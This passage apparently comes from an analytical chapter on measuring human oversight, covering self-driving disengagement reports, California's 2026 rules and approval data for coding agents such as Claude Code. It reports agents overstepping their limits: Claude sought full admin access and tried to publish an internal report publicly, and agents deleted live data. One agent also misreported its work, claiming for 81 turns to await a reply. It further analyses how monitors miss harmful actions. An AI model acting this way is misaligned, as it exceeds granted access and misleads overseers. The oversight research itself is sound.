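Moving to easier roads almost triples the figure. Telling drivers to wait and see whether the car corrects itself more than doubles it, because 33 of the 55 takeovers in this example were unnecessary. But waiting leaves less time to prevent a crash in the other 22 cases, and a car going 40 miles an hour travels about 18 metres every second.

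Drivers may start to wait longer before taking over, even if nobody tells them to. Dixit, Chand and Nair analysed the early California reports in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) and found that drivers' reaction times after a disengagement increased with the number of autonomous miles travelled. They suggested that drivers had come to trust the cars more. Drivers who had experienced more automatic disengagements were also more likely to take over on their own initiative. Both findings are correlations in company-supplied data, but they suggest that the disengagement count partly measured the drivers' state of mind.

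The last row of the table also includes miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat. Staff could still deactivate a driverless car for safety reasons, but no driver was there to notice a small error and take the wheel. In the last reporting year, driverless cars drove 4.192 million of the 9 million test miles. Dividing total miles by total disengagements therefore mixed two very different kinds of supervision.

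Miles per disengagement can also fall when nothing has become more dangerous. Suppose a company's mature cars drive 900,000 test miles with 30 disengagements, while its new model drives 100,000 miles with 100. The company averages 7,692 miles per disengagement. If the mature cars then start carrying paying passengers under a deployment permit, they are no longer included in the reports, and the company's average falls to 1,000.

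Even an accurate count of disengagements gives a shutdown that leads to a crash the same weight as one that leaves the car safely at the side of the road. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving shutting down. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to a tiny rounding discrepancy that the software wrongly treated as an error in the car's location.

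### Following one developer over time

Disengagements are more informative when one developer compares its own cars from year to year. The developer knows which roads the cars used, what it told its drivers and which software version was running, so it can keep these constant or adjust for them. Its engineers can also study each takeover.

In 13 of the takeovers Google reported, its simulator indicated that the car would have touched another object if the driver had done nothing. Eight happened over about 53,000 miles in late 2014 and five over about 370,000 miles in 2015, so the rate dropped from one every 6,600 miles to one every 74,000. If the rate had stayed constant, we would expect only one or two of the 13 in the 2014 miles, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop.

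Replaying each takeover removes most of the effect of cautious drivers, because an unnecessary takeover no longer counts. But it misses errors the driver didn't notice, unless they led to a crash. It also relies on the simulator to predict how other road users would have behaved. And Google may have driven on easier roads in 2015; the two rates alone can't rule that out.

### The rules of April 2026

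The DMV's April 2025 draft still included disengagement reports. Companies objected that drivers often took over for routine reasons that had little to do with safety, and proposed other measures. The DMV agreed and removed the reports. The problems the companies described were real, though it is reasonable to be wary when companies help choose the measure used to judge them.

The state approved the final rules on 28 April 2026. The rules vary with the car's level of automation on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 3, the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over, while at Levels 4 and 5 no one needs to be. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the reports for test cars, and a companion DMV order covers deployed ones.

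| | Test cars | Deployed cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failures that made a person take over | Monthly, if a test driver is aboard | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilisations | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular report |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | On the federal timetable | On the federal timetable |

A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour), with a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared (roughly half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. It counts only on roads with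 a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more.

Reports for test cars, other than crash reports, start 120 days after the rules take effect. That is 26 August 2026 if counted from the day of approval, so reports on failures and immobilisations in September, the first full month, are due on 15 October. The first quarterly reports for deployed cars cover July to September. It will therefore take at least a year to see a trend, and nobody can extend the old disengagement counts for comparison.

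### What the new reports can reveal

A report of a system failure should show why the driver took over, which a count of takeovers cannot. It must give the time, place and cause in language a non-technical reader can understand. Companies must also report every such failure, so they can't use a simulator to filter out the harmless ones as Google did.

However, the new definition may miss errors that come from incomplete rules. Suppose a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the car has no rule for this, and the test driver takes over to avoid blocking the junction. Every sensor and program has worked as designed. Under the old definition, the company would have had to report the takeover if it was needed for safety. Under the new one, the company could argue that there was no malfunction, but another company could reasonably report the same event because the definition includes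 cases where the car's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

Immobilisation reports record how stopped cars affect other people, and they cover deployed robotaxis, which the old reports left out. They must state how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked emergency services, stood on rail tracks or was one of several cars stopped together. Previously, the DMV learned about these events only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. San Francisco's transport authority had also collected emergency calls about stopped cars, but warned in 2023 that the calls probably covered only a fraction of the stops, since most of the reported ones happened late at night, when few people were about.

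A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows why these reports are useful and what they can miss. With the traffic lights out, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Under the new rules, Waymo would have to report any car that somebody had to retrieve or drive away, but many of these stops might not count because the cars eventually finished their trips. The reporting form makes it less clear which stops count, because it lists a command from a remote assistant among the ways to clear a stopped car, while the definition mentions only retrieval and human driving.

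An immobilisation is not always the car's fault either. In 2023, activists deliberately disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

The car's own instruments detect when braking crosses the threshold, without a person having to decide to intervene, so a change in drivers' caution has less effect on the count. The company must also state what the car was reacting to, and the possible answers include "no recognized object". A rise in such events could reveal a fault that drivers had not corrected. A car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind, and the Assembly's paper cites research that found 58% of self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal regulators investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over its cars' hard braking, and closed the case after the company changed the software.

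Hard braking is sometimes right, for example when a child runs into the road. The DMV raised its original threshold to avoid collecting many harmless manoeuvres that showed good driving. But reporting is limited to faster roads, so a robotaxi could brake sharply all day on a street with a 25-mile-an-hour limit without creating a report.

Mileage reports separate cars with test drivers from driverless ones, which corrects the problem in the last row of the earlier table, but they don't separate city streets from motorways. The DMV will know where each failure happened but not how many miles the cars drove on similar roads, so a company could still lower its failure rate by moving to easier routes. It could also lower its rate of hard braking per mile by driving more on slow streets, because the rate includes those miles but leaves out hard braking on them.

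Companies also have a new reason to keep the figures low. The California DMV says an application to deploy cars must include records of hard braking from the previous 12 months, along with failures or immobilisations. Using a figure in permit decisions can distort how companies report it, as the 1% target at naviHealth may have distorted decisions about care.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

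Crashes are closer to what the public cares about than takeovers are, but the worst crashes are rare. If a car drives *n* miles without a certain kind of crash, the upper 95% limit on the rate of such crashes is about 3/*n* per mile, by the rule of three used earlier for audits.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

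Measuring the death rate accurately takes much more driving. If *d* people die, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*d* of the rate. Reducing that margin to 20% requires about 96 deaths, which corresponds to about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

The table applies the rule of three to mileages in California, on the assumption that nobody died.

| Miles without a death | Upper limit, deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with the human rate of 1.09 |
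|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (minimum for each testing phase) | 6,000 | 5,500 times |
| 9 million (all test cars, 2024–25) | 33 | 31 times |
| 61.5 million (Waymo, 2023–25) | 4.9 | 4.5 times |
| 275 million | 1.09 | Equal |

The first row shows the mileage for ordinary cars in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must complete this distance with a test driver, and again without one, before it can deploy a driverless car. For heavy lorries the total is 1 million miles, including 200,000 in California, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech. These distances can expose common faults but are far too short to estimate death rates. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

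Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches that rate. At the same rate, human driving would result in about 47 reported injuries over 61.5 million miles, which is enough for researchers to detect a large difference between human and self-driving cars.

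Waymo's researchers published such a comparison in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver in several American cities, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than the researchers would expect from human drivers in the same places. This is much stronger evidence of safety than any disengagement figure, because it measures harm. But Waymo was studying its own cars, and the result depends on how well the researchers matched the human drivers to the roads those cars used. It is also weak evidence about other companies' cars.

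National crash counts can't yet provide the same comparison for the whole industry. The Assembly's paper reports 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026. It also reports 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths since federal reporting began in 2021. The paper doesn't give national mileage for the same periods, so readers can't calculate a crash rate. Fleets have grown quickly, so the number of crashes could rise even as the rate falls. Companies must also report minor collisions that an ordinary driver might never report.

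Crash reports come from the companies too. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Under the new rules, the DMV can require sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. The dragging happened after the impact, so investigators would also have needed the later recording.

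### Remote assistance when nobody is aboard

After a company removes the test driver, people can still intervene remotely. California defines a remote driver as someone who steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, such as a different way around a closed lane, while the car continues to drive itself.

Both can override the car by changing what it would have done, but the regular reports don't include how often they do. A company must report an immobilisation and state whether remote assistance was tried first. If the assistance works before anyone has to drive or retrieve the car, the company may have nothing to report. California will therefore learn mainly about cases where remote help failed.

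The safety case must also describe what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. This shows how the system should work, but not how much the cars use it.

Cruise disclosed more than the rules now require. In November 2023, after press reports about its remote staff, it said its cars started an assistance session about every four to five miles and spent 2–4% of their time in one. It had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Its chief executive added that cars often requested help early and resolved the problem before anyone looked at it, so many sessions were not overrides.

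The rate per mile is closer to an override rate than the number of cars per assistant, which determines how much time people have to make each decision. At Cruise's figures, each assistant would have had an average of between 0.3 sessions (2% of 15 cars) and 0.8 sessions (4% of 20 cars) open at any moment, which staff could probably manage on an ordinary day. If a power cut made a quarter of the cars request help at once, each assistant would have about four or five requests to handle.

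During the San Francisco power cut, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and waited 53 minutes on one call. Since July 2026, companies that deploy robotaxis have had to provide an emergency line that trained staff answer within 30 seconds. To meet this limit, companies will need enough staff for their busiest hour, which an average ratio of cars to assistants doesn't measure.

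A fall in requests per mile would be as ambiguous as a fall in the hospital's overrides. The software may have learned to handle more situations, its engineers may have raised the level of uncertainty at which it requests help, or the cars may have moved to easier streets. A test driver can see a mistake that the software has missed, but an assistant may not look at the car until it requests help, and it won't do so if the software misreads a junction with high confidence. To find such errors, a company could have reviewers watch recordings from randomly chosen miles in which the car made no requests, just as the hospital's auditor checks assignments that nobody changed.

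## Approvals and interruptions of AI agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and uses tools on the user's computer, for example to edit files or run programs. A robotaxi may request help every few miles, but a coding agent can ask its user for permission dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Each request gives the user a chance to override the agent. Much of the published data on how people respond comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code.

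### How a coding agent asks permission

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the relevant files, then proposes an action, such as editing one of them or running a command to install a missing package. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code used to stop for approval by default before every file edit and every such command.

The developer can approve the action once, refuse it, or tell the program to stop asking about actions of that kind. She can also interrupt the agent while it works, to correct it or take over. For a larger task, the agent may first present a plan for her to accept or reject.

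Lasting permissions can be much broader than they look. A rule that allows all Python commands permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An override rate that divides refusals by prompts excludes actions that need no prompt.

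Refusals can be hard to interpret as well. If a developer refuses a command that deletes a folder, she may object to that command or to deleting the folder at all. If the agent then puts the deletion in a script and she approves the script without reading it, the log will show one refusal and one approval. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. They recommend that agents let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired of the prompts.

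### The user's request as an incomplete rule

An agent's instructions come partly from its makers and partly from the user, whose request is usually a sentence or two. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A colleague would have known without being told not to make an internal report public. Anthropic reports that an automated check stopped Claude in both cases.

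Gaps like these seem to cause more interventions than risky commands do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A check for dangerous commands would therefore leave most of these problems to the user.

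Users welcome some actions they did not request, so counting every unrequested action as an error would overstate the error rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 participants who decided on each action individually, 30 allowed the call, but only seven allowed the assistant to post publicly that they were travelling.

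### More automatic approval and more interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how users' habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%, where a turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.

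As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic explains this as a change in how they supervise. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad command at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user who has switched the prompts off can stop the same command only by interrupting.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much of the change this could explain. Suppose every session has the same number of turns, each turn without automatic approval produces three approval prompts, and users refuse 3% of them.

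| Per 100 turns | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with automatic approval | 20 | 40 |
| Prompts | 240 | 180 |
| Refusals | 7 | 5 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| All interventions | 12 | 14 |

Interruptions nearly double, but total interventions rise only slightly. Someone looking only at refusals would conclude that oversight had weakened, and someone looking only at interruptions would conclude that it had become much stronger.

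Interruptions are also an imperfect count of overrides. In about 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

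The experienced users may not be typical either. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged at least about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable may have left before reaching that number. Those who stayed may also have taken on harder tasks, which Anthropic acknowledges would require more interruptions.

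The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. If a new version asks a good question before it goes wrong, the user doesn't need to interrupt, so interruptions can fall even though users are just as involved. Logs should therefore record the agent's questions separately from interruptions.

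### Fewer interventions by Anthropic's own staff

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the fall in interventions more encouraging, because there is no obvious reason more of the hard tasks would succeed if staff had just stopped paying attention.

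However, Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, and it may overlook the same mistakes as the agent, since both are versions of Claude. A task can also succeed while the agent does damage elsewhere, for example by deleting a file that nobody needs until the following month. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, so it is weak evidence of whether staff missed more errors in routine work.

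The average number of interventions per session also depends on how people divide their work. Suppose a developer used to do a whole job in one session and intervened six times. If she now splits it into two sessions and still intervenes six times in total, her average falls to three. The staff figures are good evidence that people needed to intervene less to get hard work done, but they do not measure how many errors people let through.

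### What a 97% approval rate shows

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, though it acknowledged that most of the commands were probably safe and routine.

The 97% approval rate is not enough to show this by itself. If no more than 3% of commands should have been refused, a perfectly careful user would approve at least 97%. If instead every refusal was right but users caught only 13.6% of wrong commands, the share that paid testers caught in the experiment described below, then about 22% of all commands (3% ÷ 13.6%) would have been wrong. The approval rate is compatible with both cases and anything in between.

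The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that users do object when they have something readable to judge. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting a plan may only be a way to ask for a revision. Users would probably reject more plans than commands even if they checked both equally carefully.

Developers' own accounts support the suspicion that people approve agents' actions carelessly. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%). Knowing about security or privacy problems with agents did not seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of any, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who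 had not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't fully explain it, but it doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless.

Users sometimes approve harmful actions because the prompt is unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that 80 involved automatic approval, and 31 involved a user who approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even a careful reader can't judge the command without opening the script.

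### Dangerous commands in a test with 1,053 people

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands by planting them in a coding study of 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model decides whether an action may go ahead.

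Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it 937 times (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table comparing their decisions.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and auto mode had both checked every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, when their overall catch rate would have predicted about 16. This suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise. Adding a human reviewer therefore helped even less than the testers' low catch rate implied.

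The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, consistent with research on attention. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start.

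Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers, so the test deserves a close look. Some of its conditions probably made people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they usually are. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. A developer has a stronger reason to stop a command that would erase her own work, and she may notice more readily that it has nothing to do with her task. On the other hand, people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so subtler ones might have been harder to catch.

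The experiment also gives no figure for the share of safe commands that auto mode would have blocked. A check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones, so this result doesn't show how much useful work auto mode would have prevented.

Even so, the gap between auto mode and the testers is very large. If developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 41%. The experiment is strong evidence that auto mode is better than people at refusing commands like these, though the testers' 13.6% catch rate may not hold for developers in general.

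The developer Simon Willison, replying to Anthropic's announcement, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them safe. He also pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Independent tests of people overseeing agents

Participants in Yan's experiment had a much higher catch rate than Anthropic's testers. Those asked to review every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They had advantages that Anthropic's testers lacked. They saw only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language. Seven of the prompts deserved a refusal by Yan's standard, so participants were often reminded that the assistant could overstep. Buying an unrequested lounge pass is also a different kind of error from running a destructive command. The two results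 are compatible, but they show that a catch rate measured with one kind of prompt can be a poor predictor of the rate with another.

Overseeing a coding agent involves judging the code it writes as well as approving its actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect but passed all the automatic checks supplied with the task. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

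Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a nonzero balance.

Most failures occurred even though participants had checked the work. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond what the task required, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant. A log that counted tests would therefore have overstated how effective the oversight was.

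Confidence was no better as a guide. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair.

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the 39% figure applies to these particular defects, not to programmers' general ability. The study found that people who seem busy overseeing an agent, and feel sure of the result, can still miss most of its hidden errors. This finding is independent of Anthropic's test of permission prompts, which the study did not repeat.

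### Errors of the automated check

In auto mode, safe actions go ahead without a prompt. When a safety check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program returns to manual approval.

Once software does most of the checking, the user's override rate covers only the few decisions that reach her. The share of actions that the software blocks is an alternative measure with the same weakness as the override rate. It mixes the same three unknowns, with *h* and *f* now describing the software check instead of a person.

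An earlier test of the check gives some values for *h* and *f*. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's results, the complete check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than it should. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

The first stage of the check, used alone, missed only 6.6% of these cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The next table applies both sets of rates to a hypothetical 10,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful.

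| | First stage alone | Complete check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Safe actions blocked | 848 | 40 |

The complete check lets through about two more harmful actions but makes about 800 fewer needless blocks. This may be a good tradeoff, because people who are constantly blocked needlessly may turn the check off. It would be a bad one if either of those two harmful actions could erase a company's records. Reporting only the needless blocks or only the missed harmful actions would hide this tradeoff.

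With the complete check, the software blocks about 0.57% of the 10,000 actions. If that rate falls to 0.44%, the agent may have improved, so that only five actions are harmful and about one gets through. Or the check may have become more lenient, so that it blocks 0.34% of the safe actions and only half of the original 20 harmful ones, letting ten through. To tell which happened, someone has to plant harmful actions and audit a sample of the actions the check allowed, as the hospital did for its coordinators.

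A block also doesn't prove that the check caught an unsafe action. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, included a block, which Anthropic presented as evidence that auto mode was useful. But needless blocks alone could produce that figure. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions, and these errors are independent, a session of 26 safe actions has about a 10% chance of at least one needless block.

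Outside researchers Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that most other automated checks judge a command by its text, although its effect depends on the programs it runs and the files already present. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A separate AI model then reads a report of the changes and decides whether to keep or undo them.

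On a set of test tasks called SABER, harm occurred in 6.7% of cases with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. On a second set, where the harm was hidden inside the tools that a command ran, it occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the others. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of the safe versions of these tasks. The researchers built both Caper and the second set, so the size of Caper's lead needs independent confirmation. But the results suggest that an 89% catch rate on clearly dangerous commands may not carry over to commands that look harmless.

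### Counting the harm itself

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode. An AI model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, from users who had agreed to share their data. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

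This is closer to a measure of residual risk than approval rates are, but the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Then 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. The comparison needs the total number of sessions in each mode and some adjustment for the kind of work people do in each.

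Any count of harms is also incomplete until people have had time to discover them. In 2026, OpenAI did not learn of an incident involving a Medicare portal until weeks after it happened. Any assessment of its agents' safety based on the incidents known during those weeks would have missed it.

Errors can stay hidden for a long time even within a single task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and its effect appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but usually no agent acted on it. An AI model did the analysis, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

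In another example they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding him in the company's chat system, and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody restored the account's name. A user who checked at any point would have seen an agent waiting for a reply, with no action to refuse.

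Delayed discovery can create a false improvement. Suppose agents cause 12 harmful incidents every quarter. Staff discover four by the end of the quarter, four more in the next quarter and the last four in the quarter after that. At the end of the year, the record looks like this:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Incidents known at the end of the year | 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

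The number of known incidents falls by two-thirds although nothing has changed. Managers can avoid mistaking this for a real drop by recording when each incident happened as well as when someone discovered it, and by comparing quarters after equal waiting times. In this example, four of each quarter's incidents are known by the end of that quarter. Managers also need a record of what the agent did, so that they can trace the damage to its cause. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

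### Fewer decisions or better-placed ones

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents weaken the human oversight they depend on. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and the agent produces information faster than they can read it. As the agent takes over more of the work, users practise less and lose track of what is happening. Training agents on feedback from these users could reinforce the problem. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers and preserve their skills.

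Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. On this view, removing routine prompts leaves people more attention for the decisions that deserve it. Mitchell and colleagues also object to a stream of prompts that people stop reading, but they disagree with Anthropic about what happens to the user once the prompts are gone.

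The rise in interruptions among experienced users supports Anthropic's view to some extent, because people who had lost interest would be unlikely to interrupt more. But it doesn't show how many errors users missed. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of automation or from tasks such as essay writing, so it can't show how quickly a developer's judgement declines.

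Yan's study tests more directly whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In one group, an AI model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. But people in this group blocked 54% of those seven, no more than people who had to decide on all 18 actions. The day was short and caused little fatigue, so removing routine prompts might help more after hundreds of them.

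A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task, and in total they blocked only about 40%. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

What the user sees when deciding seems to matter at least as much as how often she has to decide. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files without close review. This is only a correlation, but such developers had something concrete to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers began exercising oversight before the agent acted, while they were configuring it and planning the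 work. Rejecting a bad plan at that stage can prevent dozens of bad actions, none of which will appear in a log as an override.

Attention may also fade quickly between important decisions, after as little as one success by the agent. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence.

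Auto mode depends on the user's attention when it hands control back, which it may do after its check has blocked three commands in a row. A user who has seen few prompts until then should be less tired of them than someone who has already answered 50, but she may know less about what the agent has been doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For those changes, the plan, the exact edits and enough time to read them are likely to help reviewers more than another request for approval.

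## Setting up and acting on override monitoring

An audit or a set of planted errors can explain a surprising result in one quarter. The hospital has to repeat its measurements on a schedule to notice the next change in time, and its managers have to decide beforehand how to respond to each result.

Monitoring takes about 100 hours a quarter, equal to about 13% of the 780 hours that coordinators spend at the desk. This assumes that auditors and reviewers work at the coordinators' pace of about 12 minutes for each assignment they open. At that pace, an auditor needs 60 hours to check 300 unchanged assignments, and two reviewers need 40 hours in total to judge a random 100 overrides. The estimate excludes the time needed to invent 40 planted errors.

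### Five measures reported together

Five measures are enough for a quarterly report. The table shows what the hospital would expect in the starting quarter and a year later under each of the two main explanations for the fall in overrides. It assumes that coordinators have two hours to change an assignment before the list becomes final.

| Measure | Starting quarter | Better software | Disengaged operators |
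|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4.72% | 2.68% | 2.68% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 59% | 26% | 37% |
| Planted errors caught | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Errors found in 300 unchanged assignments | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Time within which 95% of overrides happened | 95 minutes | 95 minutes | 95 minutes |

Only the planted errors and the audit point to the right explanation. The audit has to run for a while, because finding one error instead of four could easily be luck. Over a year of audits, the hospital would expect about 15 errors at the starting rate and about four with the better software, which is a much clearer difference.

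The last measure shows whether people can act soon enough. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose it in *SecODD* for AI agents that defend computer networks, for example by cutting off an infected server. They define the probability of intervention as the chance that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set time. An agent passes their test if 95% of overrides come within that time and, for the most consequential actions, the log shows that two people approved.

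Response times leave out errors that nobody noticed, but planted errors can fill this gap. If coordinators catch 28 of the 40 planted errors but change two of them after the list is final, they intervened in time in 26 of 40 cases, or 65%. That figure is closer to what Kang and colleagues define than the 95-minute response time is.

Being able to intervene quickly doesn't make up for a missing fact either. In one of their scenarios, an agent mistakes an approved bulk file transfer for an attack and isolates a server that customers depend on. The agent passes the test's criteria for human intervention and recovery, but it fails overall because its limits did not include the transfer period. The exercise was done on paper, so it illustrates the test but doesn't show how well the test works in practice.

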